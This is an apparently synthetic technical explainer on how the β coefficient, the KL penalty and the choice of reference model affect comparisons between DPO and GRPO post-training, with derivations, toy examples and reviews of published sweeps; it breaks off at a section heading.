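# How KL regularization, reference models and tuning effort affect comparisons of DPO and GRPO

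## What do β, the reference model and the KL penalty do?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are methods of post-training, in which developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent text so that it gives better answers. DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one labeled as better. In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward model to human preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO.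 In their original forms, both methods also keep the model close to its starting point, and a coefficient called β sets how strongly they do so.

It is hard to tell from a results table whether DPO or GRPO is better. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Before this training, the model solved 47.4% of Math500, a standard test set. Starting from that same model, DPO on responses generated once, before training began, reached 53.7%, and GRPO on responses generated anew at every update reached 58.1%. The 4.4-point gap has at least three possible causes: the GRPO run used fresh data, the loss functions differed, and β was 0.1 for DPO but 0.001 for GRPO. For anyone studying the effect of fresh data, the differences in loss function and β are confounds,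 meaning differences between runs, other than the one under study, that can change the outcome.

### Three models and a measure of distance

A training run uses up to three copies of the same network. The policy, π_θ, is the copy being trained, with weights θ. The reference model, π_ref, is the copy that the policy's distance is measured from, usually the checkpoint where training starts. The rollout policy, π_old, is the copy that generated the training responses. The three are easy to confuse because they can be identical at the first step, but they diverge as the run goes on.

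The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, the sum runs over all possible responses y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so in practice one samples responses from the policy and averages the difference between the two models' log-probabilities (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The result is zero when the models agree and large when the policy puts a lot of probability on text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Practitioners call it "KL distance", although, unlike a true distance, it generally changes when the two models are swapped.

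Rafailov and colleagues give the standard reasons for keeping the policy near the reference model. A learned reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on, so a policy that moves too far from the reference can get high scores for bad responses. The policy can also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Lambert's examples of optimization gone wrong include repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters.

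### The objective and its optimum

The aim that DPO inherits from earlier reinforcement learning is to choose the policy that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward and the average runs over the policy's own responses. β works as a price: each nat of divergence costs β units of reward.

This problem has an exact solution. Divide the objective by −β, and the task becomes to minimize the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) − r/β. That expression is the logarithm of a single ratio, with π_θ on top and π_ref · exp(r/β) underneath. The quantity underneath does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its total, Z(x). What is left to minimize is the KL divergence between π_θ and this rescaled distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

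π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy, in other words, is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers. The reference model gives the worse answer probability 0.8 and the better one 0.2; their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 0.5 the better answer's weight is 0.2 × exp(2), or 1.48, while the worse answer keeps its 0.8. The better answer's share of the total is therefore 0.65. The same arithmetic for three values of β gives:

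| β | Multiplier on the better answer, exp(1/β) | Its probability at the optimum | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 0.999 | 1.61 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 matters a good deal here. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.001, the two values in the Math500 case, would change almost nothing, because at 0.1 the better answer already has nearly all the probability. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, since only the ratio r/β enters the formula. For example, rewards of 0 and 10 at β = 1 give exactly the same policy as rewards of 0 and 1 at β = 0.1.

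The choice of reference model can matter as much as β, because two runs with the same β but different reference models have different optimal policies. If the reference model had given the better answer a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 would give it a probability of 0.13 instead of 0.65.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues run the formula backwards. If a reward determines an optimal policy, then a policy also determines the reward for which it would be optimal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

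r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), again a sum over all possible responses. It drops out thanks to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a labeller prefers response y_w to response y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference between the rewards counts, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Put the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π*, ask for the parameters that make the observed preferences most likely, and the DPO loss follows:

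L_DPO = −E log σ( β log [ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log [ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference model's. In the two-answer example with β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, which makes their implicit rewards about 0.59 and −0.41. Both are about 0.41 below the true rewards of 1 and 0, so the difference between them is still 1.

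The DPO loss has no KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, imposed through the reference model. That is right about the optimum, but the loss measures the policy's movement only on responses in the dataset. Lambert points out that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and lowers the rejected one faster. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. β is also inside σ, so it both scales the gradient and determines how soon a well-separated pair stops contributing, as *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows by differentiating the loss. A coefficient in front of a separate penalty has neither effect.

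### The GRPO loss

GRPO descends from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect and then credits the policy only for doing better than predicted. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* drops it and uses the group for the baseline. For a question q, the rollout policy writes G responses, a reward function scores them, and response i receives the advantage

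A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

If four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. These advantages would be the same if a correct answer got a reward of 10 instead of 1. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, the policy learns nothing from the rewards.

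Every token t of response i then contributes

min( ρ A_i , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β · k

and GRPO maximizes the average of this over the tokens of each response and then over the group. The symbol ρ stands for the ratio π_θ/π_old for that token. Clipping limits how much the policy can gain by moving away from the copy that wrote the responses: once it has made a good token more than 1 + ε times as likely as before, the clipped expression offers no reason to go further, and the same holds below 1 − ε for a bad token. The other piece, k, is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model:

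k = π_ref/π_θ − log( π_ref/π_θ ) − 1

This is never negative, and its average over the policy's own samples equals the true divergence. In the two-answer example, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 samples the better answer with probability 0.65, where k is 0.485, and the worse one with probability 0.35, where k is 0.455. The weighted average is 0.47, which matches the divergence in the table above.

The original GRPO constrains the policy in two ways. Clipping compares the policy with π_old, a recent copy that is regularly updated, and limits the change made on one batch of responses. The KL penalty compares it with π_ref and limits the drift over the whole period for which that model stays in place. Clipping can't replace the penalty, because a policy can take many small permitted steps and end up far from where it began. In the main *DeepSeekMath* run, clipping had no effect because the policy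 made only one update on each batch, and at that update π_θ and π_old are still the same model. The KL penalty was active, with β = 0.04.

Many later runs omit the KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves it out "to encourage exploration", and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Without the penalty, the formula no longer includes the reference model.

| Formula | Policy π_θ | Rollout policy π_old | Reference π_ref |
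|---|---|---|---|
| Shared objective | yes | no | yes, in the KL term |
| DPO loss | yes | no | yes, in both implicit rewards |
| GRPO with KL penalty | yes | yes, in the ratio ρ | yes, in the estimate k |
| GRPO without KL penalty | yes | yes, in the ratio ρ | no |

The three models also change on different schedules. In *DeepSeekMath*'s algorithm, the policy changes at every update, and the rollout policy is refreshed for every new batch of questions. The reference model stays fixed through many batches until an outer loop replaces it with the current policy, a step called a reference reset.

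### Offline, semi-online and online data

π_old does not appear in the DPO loss, and this has a practical consequence: DPO can train on responses from any source, including a copy of the policy that is a thousand updates out of date or a different model entirely. Whether the data are fresh is a separate decision from whether to use DPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues describe that decision with one number, s, which is the number of updates between two refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Training is online when s = 1, semi-online when s is larger but finite, and offline when s = ∞, since all responses then date from before the first update. They tried semi-online DPO with s at 5, 10 and 100. At each refresh, the generator receives the policy's current weights. It then generates responses, a checker or reward model scores them, and the program builds pairs for DPO or passes the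 scores directly to GRPO. For mathematics, each pair combined a correct and an incorrect response, both chosen at random. For open-ended requests, it combined the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

GRPO has less freedom to train on stale responses. Its ratio ρ corrects for some staleness, but Lanchantin and colleagues doubted that the theory behind this correction carries over from PPO to an advantage computed for a whole response, and they ran GRPO only at s = 1. So the common pairing of offline DPO with online GRPO comes partly from how much staleness each loss tolerates and partly from habit.

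*DeepSeekMath* reports an experiment on the freshness of training responses that uses neither DPO nor GRPO. It uses rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own correct responses. One version sampled all its responses from the starting model, while the online version sampled them from the current policy. The two performed about equally well early in training, but the online version did better later. This makes sense because the policy and the starting model write nearly the same things at first.

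### What a comparison can vary

Two runs that start from the same model and use the same prompts and source of reward can still differ in four ways: the loss, the freshness of the data, the regularization (β and the choice and handling of the reference model) and the tuning budget. *DeepSeekMath* instead divides training methods into data source, reward function and algorithm. That scheme is useful for describing a method, but it groups the loss with the regularization and leaves out tuning.

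The tuning budget is the number of hyperparameter settings tried for a method before its best result is reported. It does not appear in any formula, and it can differ between experiments in the same paper. Rafailov and colleagues tried four values of β, from 0.05 to 5, when training a model to write positive film reviews. For their summarization experiment, they said they had not meaningfully tuned β and that DPO might therefore do better than their figures showed.

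The first three can be read from the settings that Lanchantin and colleagues list for their mathematics runs:

| Run | Loss | Responses regenerated | β | Reference model | Math500 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | DPO | never | 0.1 | fixed | 53.7% (1.6) |
| Semi-online DPO | DPO | every 100 updates | 0.1 | updated | 58.9% (1.2) |
| Online DPO | DPO | every update | 0.1 | updated | 58.7% (1.2) |
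| GRPO | GRPO | every update | 0.001 | fixed | 58.1% (1.3) |

Online DPO is a much better comparison for offline DPO than GRPO is, because the loss and β stay the same. Its 5-point gain over offline DPO makes it hard to attribute the original gap to GRPO's loss. But the two DPO runs also handled the reference model differently. The offline run kept its starting checkpoint as the reference throughout, while the online run updated the reference along with the generator, so its policy could move further from its starting point. Fresh data may well explain most of the gain, but we can't tell how much from these two rows because both the data and the reference changed.

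The near-tie between online DPO and GRPO is ambiguous for a similar reason. The two runs use equally fresh data, but they differ in the loss, β and the treatment of the reference model. Perhaps none of these differences matters much on this task, or perhaps one helped GRPO while another held it back. It is also unclear which run was held closer to its reference model, because the β of 0.1 inside DPO's σ is not directly comparable to the β of 0.001 that multiplies GRPO's KL penalty.

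## Does the same β mean the same thing in DPO and GRPO?

β means different things in DPO and GRPO. In GRPO, it weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so setting β = 0 removes that penalty. DPO's β scales the whole training signal, so the policy learns nothing at β = 0. A sweep over the same β values for both methods therefore compares different things at each value, and the mismatch is greatest at zero.

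### What β does to an update

For a preference pair, let h be the margin by which the policy has shifted toward the preferred response, compared with the reference model:

h = log [ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − log [ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ]

The DPO loss on that pair is −log σ(βh), and a step of gradient descent pushes h upward with weight

β · σ(−βh)

Rafailov and colleagues derived this gradient and emphasized the second factor, which is large when the implicit rewards put the two responses in the wrong order. The weight also includes the factor β. The policy and the reference are the same model when training starts, so h = 0 and the weight is β/2, and halving β halves the first gradient.

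In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) measured the first gradient when training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a public set of preference pairs. Over a twentyfold range of β, the gradient's size was proportional to β to within about 2%. At β = 0, the loss is log 2 for every pair regardless of the policy, so the gradient is zero.

For GRPO, suppose the policy makes one update per batch, as in the main *DeepSeekMath* run, so that clipping has no effect. Differentiating the objective then gives each token of response i the weight

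A_i + β · ( π_ref/π_θ − 1 )

A positive weight makes the token more likely. β appears only in the second term, which is zero at the first update because the policy and the reference still agree. Given the same samples, the first GRPO update is therefore the same at β = 1 as at β = 0.001. After that, the second term pulls down tokens that the policy has made more likely than they are under the reference, and pushes up those it has made less likely. The downward pull on a token never exceeds β, however far the policy has moved from the reference. At β = 0, the weight is just the advantage.

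At β = 0, GRPO's objective no longer distinguishes between policies with the same expected reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works this out for a checker that gives 1 to correct responses and 0 to the rest. Infinitely many policies then get the top score, and one that repeats a single correct answer does as well as one that uses all of them. In the paper's toy example, the reference model gives three correct responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and spreads the other half over wrong ones. As β shrinks toward zero, the best policy under the shared objective approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps the reference's proportions among the correct responses. At exactly zero, that policy ties with every other policy that is always correct.

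GRPO can optimize for reward with either a very small β or a β of zero, though the two settings can lead to different policies. In DPO, with the learning rate held fixed, both settings leave the policy close to where it started.

### How far DPO moves at a given β

DPO treats σ(βh) as the probability that a labeller would prefer y_w. For that modelled preference to reach 95%, βh has to equal log 19, or 2.94. The margin this takes depends heavily on β:

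| β | Margin h at which the modelled preference is 95% (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 294 |

By then the weight on the pair has fallen to a tenth of its initial value, so the pair contributes little more. A margin of 29 nats multiplies the odds between the two responses by about six trillion. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the same β has quite different consequences for essays and one-line answers. With two responses of 200 tokens each, the policy can reach this margin by making every token of the preferred response about 8% more likely and every token of the rejected one about 7% less likely. With two responses of ten tokens each, it would have to change the probability of each token by a factor of more than four.

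The loss can keep falling past the 95% mark, though. Suppose that 80% of labellers prefer y_w and that the dataset contains many labels for the pair. The average loss is then lowest where σ(βh) = 0.8, so β determines the best margin, which is 13.9 nats at β = 0.1. But if the pair has only one label, the loss −log σ(βh) keeps falling as h grows, at any positive β, and no finite margin minimizes it.

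Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always wins, DPO's optimal policy gives the other a probability of zero, however strong the KL regularization. They add that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% when there are only a few labels. They argue that conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback suffers less from this because developers regularize the separate reward model, so its scores stay finite.

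In a real network, preference pairs share weights and push them in conflicting directions, so margins don't grow without bound. But much of the limit on their growth comes from the learning rate and the number of updates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as an additional form of regularization for this reason.

In Kruzhilov's simple model, training on a pair effectively ends once its weight, β · σ(−βh), drops below a tolerance that depends on gradient noise, the learning-rate schedule and the length of the run. If the starting weight, β/2, is already below the tolerance, training effectively never starts. Just above that range, a larger β moves the policy further from the reference. At still higher values, pairs saturate at smaller margins and the policy ends up closer to the reference again. The Qwen3-4B runs followed this pattern. With plain stochastic gradient descent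 at one learning rate, the policy hardly moved at the smallest values of β. It moved furthest at β = 0.002, reaching a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at β = 0.01.

That explains why descriptions of DPO's β contradict each other. The usual account is that a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference, while *SP2DPO* associates smaller values with softer updates and tighter anchoring. The first describes where the policy can end up given enough training, and the second describes the size of each update. AdamW, the optimizer in most language-model training, partly cancels β's effect on step size because it rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. Even so, Kruzhilov found that DPO with AdamW barely trained when β was very small.

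The learning rate can also change the outcome without visibly changing the loss. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and another with β doubled and the learning rate halved. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) reports that a higher β made DPO more stable and often allowed larger learning rates, but seemed to limit peak accuracy even after the learning rate was tuned.

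Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, IPO, to make the regularization constrain the policy again. IPO is a squared error with its minimum at h = 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1, so β has a definite meaning even when every label is one-sided.

Even a definite margin between two responses doesn't determine the probabilities of other responses. Suppose the reference model gives each response in a pair a probability of 0.2 and the policy gives them 0.02 and 0.002. The margin is log 10, or 2.3 nats. The margin and the loss would be the same if the policy gave them 0.36 and 0.036, but in the first case almost 98% of the probability lies on other responses. Offline DPO affects those other responses only through the model weights they share with the pair, while GRPO's KL penalty applies to responses sampled from the current policy. The proof that IPO has a unique optimum assumes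 that the data cover every response the reference model could produce, which no dataset of text can do.

Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes training models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, then testing them on largely unrelated commonsense and mathematics tasks. Scores fell significantly after both DPO and IPO, but held up under the paper's own method, which adds an explicit regularization term. The result favors the method the paper proposes, so it deserves some caution, but IPO's decline is what one would expect if the problem lies outside the dataset as well as in the size of the margins.

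### How GRPO's β changes from prompt to prompt

GRPO's β is easier to interpret, but it isn't a fixed price either. The reason is the division by the group's standard deviation. Write σ_r for that deviation, to keep it apart from the sigmoid. For one prompt, GRPO maximizes roughly

(r − mean) / σ_r − β · KL

Multiplying this by σ_r leaves the best policy for the prompt unchanged and gives

(r − mean) − βσ_r · KL

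The penalty per nat of divergence is therefore βσ_r in units of the original reward, where σ_r is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) calls this the effective regularization constant. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model's success rate on a prompt is p, σ_r in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the effective constant is 0.02 for a prompt that the model solves half the time, about 0.009 at a success rate of 5%, and 0.004 at 1%.

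These figures treat the standard deviation of the reward as fixed, but it changes as the policy learns. If a prompt's success rate rises from 50% to 95%, its effective β falls from 0.02 to 0.009. Regularization toward the reference model therefore weakens as the policy becomes more certain, even though the configured β stays at 0.04.

DPO has no counterpart to this because its loss contains no reward scores, but its β is ambiguous in another way. The general Bradley–Terry model includes a scale for how noisy labellers are, and Kruzhilov points out that the β in DPO's loss is the KL coefficient divided by that scale. The usual derivation sets the scale to 1. With preference labels alone, we can't distinguish a large KL coefficient with noisy labellers from a small one with consistent labellers.

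### Where GRPO settles

Vojnovic and Yun show that the original GRPO algorithm does not settle on the policy given by the exponential formula from which DPO starts, although Dymetman treats GRPO as a method for reaching that policy. If GRPO did aim at it, one could convert between the two kinds of β. Vojnovic and Yun leave out clipping and look for stationary policies, meaning policies that GRPO would no longer change if it drew its samples from them.

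The gradient above gives their result quickly if we treat each response as a single unit. At a stationary policy, every response in use must have the same weight, or GRPO could improve its objective by moving probability from one to another. The weights average to zero under the policy, so each one must be zero:

A(y) + β · ( π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 ) = 0

Here A(y) is the expected advantage of response y. Solving for the policy gives

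π(y) = π_ref(y) / ( 1 − A(y)/β )

Under GRPO, the reference probability is divided by a linear expression instead of multiplied by an exponential. This happens because the gradient of GRPO's KL estimate, taken on the policy's own samples, matches that of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. Vojnovic and Yun show that reweighting this estimate and dropping the division by the standard deviation would bring GRPO close to the exponential form.

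Their solutions for two possible answers show the size of the difference. Take the earlier example, in which the reference model gives the better answer a probability of 0.2 and the rewards are 0 and 1. The probability of the better answer ends up at:

| β | Shared objective (exponential form) | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
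| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.92 | 0.994 |
| 0.04 | over 0.9999 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

No single factor converts between the columns. With large groups, GRPO moves further from the reference model than the optimum of the shared objective at high β, and less far at low β. Group size also changes the result, although most people would regard it as a matter of computing budget.

The formula also implies that any response the policy still uses must have an expected advantage below β. The penalty's pull is limited, so a response whose advantage exceeds β keeps becoming more likely. With two possible answers and large groups, the better one ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), which is 99.8% at β = 0.04, however unlikely it was under the reference model. Vojnovic and Yun suggest that at 0.04, then the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library, the outcome may mostly reflect the reward. The probability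 bound describes where training would end, and a real run may stop long before that. If the better answer is so rare that the policy never samples it, GRPO cannot reinforce it.

Although the two forms differ, under both, responses with equal rewards keep the proportions that the reference model gave them at any β above zero. Dymetman's point about very small β therefore also applies to GRPO's actual stationary policy.

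### A sweep over β on an audio equalizer

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo et al., 2026) tests offline DPO and online GRPO at the same four values of β. The models receive a request such as "make it warmer" and must answer with two coordinates between −6 and 6, which set a loudspeaker's equalizer. The reward comes from a map of how often people liked each setting, which the researchers built from about 90,000 listener reactions. For GRPO, an answer in the wrong format gets −1, the lowest possible reward.

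They trained the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct and tested them on requests about vocal clarity, a topic absent from training. The score is the value on the map of the model's most probable answer, rescaled for each request so that 1 is the best setting and 0 the worst. Malformed answers count as 0. The results below give the score, with its standard deviation, and the share of answers in the correct format:

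| β | Model | GRPO score | GRPO format | DPO score | DPO format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5B | 0.44 ± 0.08 | 100% | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5B | 0.52 ± 0.10 | 100% | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5B | 0.49 ± 0.14 | 100% | 0.31 ± 0.27 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 1.5B | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 100% | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5B | 0.52 ± 0.10 | 100% | 0.33 ± 0.22 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.5B | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 100% | 0.32 ± 0.27 | 69% |
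| 1.0 | 0.5B | 0.50 ± 0.10 | 94% | 0.30 ± 0.25 | 98% |
| 1.0 | 1.5B | 0.51 ± 0.09 | 100% | 0.07 ± 0.23 | 10% |

For comparison, untrained models were given a detailed prompt that included a dictionary from words to coordinates. Qwen 0.5B scored 0.25 with 54% correct format. Qwen 1.5B scored 0.49 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.56, both with 100% correct format.

Stylianou and colleagues interpret the results in the DPO columns as format collapse. They argue that with a low β, the policy moves sharply away from its starting point, and offline data can't correct kinds of malformed output that appear only during training. GRPO samples these outputs and penalizes them immediately.

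This can't explain the rows at β = 0 if the runs used the standard loss that Stylianou and colleagues print. That loss is constant at β = 0, so the policy would not have changed. They describe no other loss for this setting, and they state that they deliberately tested both methods in their plain versions. The most likely explanation is that these two rows show the untrained Qwen models. The trained models were given a minimal prompt without the dictionary, and Stylianou and colleagues don't report how often an untrained model gets the format right with that prompt. The 54% and 100% above come from the detailed prompt.

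Another row suggests the same thing. At β = 1.0 the 1.5B model gets the format right only 10% of the time, and Stylianou and colleagues suggest a very large β may over-constrain the model. Staying close to the starting model would hurt the format only if the starting model rarely produced the right format. GRPO's success is compatible with this. GRPO needs some sampled answers to be valid, because a group in which every answer gets −1 has no advantages to learn from, but a model can occasionally produce valid coordinates even when its most probable answer is malformed.

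The code may also have switched to a different loss at zero. Kruzhilov shows that dividing DPO's loss by β and subtracting a constant gives a version that has a limit at β = 0. In that limit, the loss rewards increases in the margin equally strongly however large the margin already is, and it was less stable in Kruzhilov's runs than any positive β. A run with that loss could well have destroyed the format. It is unclear from the published paper which of these happened, so the 0% rows are poor evidence that DPO breaks down without regularization.

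The remaining rows still show a large gap. At the three positive values of β, DPO's format rate ranges from 0% to 98% and GRPO's from 94% to 100%. For the smaller model, DPO's rate climbs steadily with β, which is consistent with weak regularization doing damage. The size of the margins may help explain this. An answer such as [1.5, -3.2] is only about ten tokens long, so at β = 0.1 a margin of 29 nats means very large changes to each token's probability. Once the brackets and comma are nearly certain, they are hard to make more likely, so much of the margin has to come from making rejected answers less likely, and many of those contain the same brackets and commas.

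It is unclear how much of the gap is due to online data, because the GRPO runs also had a different loss, a β with a different meaning, twice the learning rate (10⁻⁵ versus 5 × 10⁻⁶) and an effective batch size of 128 instead of 12. They took about six hours per model, compared with one hour for DPO. DPO had more help in one respect. When the model's own samples missed the best coordinates on the map, the researchers found them by direct search and included them in the preferred answers. DPO's rejected answers included malformed ones, but only of the kinds the starting model already wrote.

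The sweep supports a narrower claim, that GRPO can keep the format without any KL penalty when the reward penalizes bad format directly. The sweep has no run of online DPO with pairs built from fresh samples by the same rule, which would have tested whether fresh samples alone are enough.

Stylianou and colleagues then combined the two methods. They first trained a model with GRPO at β = 0.5 and sampled answers from it. They put answers with rewards above 0.8 into a preferred pool, and malformed answers and those with rewards below −0.2 into a rejected pool. If the model had missed any of the ten best peaks on the map for a request, they added the coordinates of those peaks to the preferred pool. Finally, they trained the GRPO model on the resulting pairs with DPO at β = 1.0, using the GRPO model itself as the reference.

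For the 1.5B model, the best version of this pipeline scored 0.60, compared with 0.52 after GRPO alone. Four more runs with different random seeds averaged 0.58. The gain depended on the group size in the GRPO stage. Across five group sizes and two models, the DPO stage raised the score in four cases and lowered it in six.

The second stage used the same loss and β = 1.0 as the DPO run in which the 1.5B model got the format right only 10% of the time. In the pipeline, that model's format rate was 100% at four of the five group sizes and 78% at the other. The starting point, the reference model and the source of the training answers had all changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reference alone. But β = 1.0 now held the policy close to a model that always wrote valid coordinates, whereas the earlier reference model probably seldom did.

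## How much do β and the choice of a fixed reference change DPO's results?

One of the earliest published sweeps shows that β alone can turn DPO from a failure into a success. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, trained BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on its own translations. The model wrote eight translations of each Chinese sentence. BLEURT, a neural network that rates translations, then compared them with one another, and those most similar to the rest became the preferred responses in offline DPO pairs. β was the only DPO hyperparameter that the researchers tuned. They tested the results on Chinese-to-English news with BLEURT, with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, and with COMET, another neural metric:

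| β | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 16.4 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 11.8 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 16.4 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 77.9 |

At β = 0.1, DPO made the model much worse on BLEU and COMET and clearly better on BLEURT. At β = 0.9, it improved all three. BLEURT is the least reliable of the three here because it was also used to rank the training pairs, so a loosely constrained policy could raise its BLEURT score without translating better. Yang and colleagues found that small values of β led to repetitive output, which BLEU and COMET penalize heavily. Their main experiments used β = 0.7 and typically gained about 2 points of COMET, while COMET varied by 6.6 points across the β sweep.

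### How weak the constraint can be

For chat models, the best β is often much smaller. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) trained versions of Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B that had already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. It used 64,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from several models. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which measure how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. The last column comes from a smaller experiment with the same recipe.

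| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | not run | not run | degenerate |

Zephyr and Tulu 2, the projects that supplied the 7B models, had both used β = 0.1. Lowering β to 0.02 more than doubled DPO's gain on Tulu-2-7B, from 0.9 to 2.0 points. But at 0.01 the model was worse than before DPO, and at 0.005 it no longer produced usable text. Mistral-7B could be trained with a smaller β than Tulu-2-7B, but its score fell by almost 4 points between 0.01 and 0.005.

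Some differences in the table are too small to be meaningful. AlpacaEval 2 has about 800 prompts, so a win rate near 16% has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points by a simple binomial estimate. Mistral-7B's scores at 0.02 and 0.01 are effectively tied, and apart from the collapse, the differences in the Qwen column could all be noise. The larger drops on the two 7B models are less likely to be noise. The sweep also used only one training recipe, so the best β could be different at another learning rate.

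To find the cause, Liu and colleagues examined the probabilities the model assigned to responses. Before DPO, Mistral-7B gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in only 43.5% of validation pairs. After DPO with β = 0.1, this rose to 49.5%, although the implicit reward ranked 71.8% of the pairs correctly. The two figures differ because the implicit reward measures how far the policy has moved relative to the reference. If the reference strongly favors the rejected response, the policy can move a long way toward the preferred one and still give it a lower probability. At β = 0.01 the policy's probabilities ranked 60.5% of pairs correctly, and at β = 0.005 they ranked 70.4% correctly, even though its answers had become worse.

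The damage seems to come from a small set of tokens whose probabilities change enormously. A token whose log-probability falls 10 nats below the reference is about 22,000 times less likely. The end-of-response token lost the most probability, and it lost more as β fell, so answers got longer. DPO's loss depends on the total log-probability of each response and does not limit individual tokens separately.

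The same study also varied the reference on Mistral-7B, using the best β for each version. Ordinary DPO scored highest, at 16.25. The score was 13.63 when the reference was the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt, and 12.84 with no reference. Answers averaged 745 tokens with no reference, compared with 359 under ordinary DPO. All three versions scored above the starting model's 7.57.

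### When the reference is a stronger model

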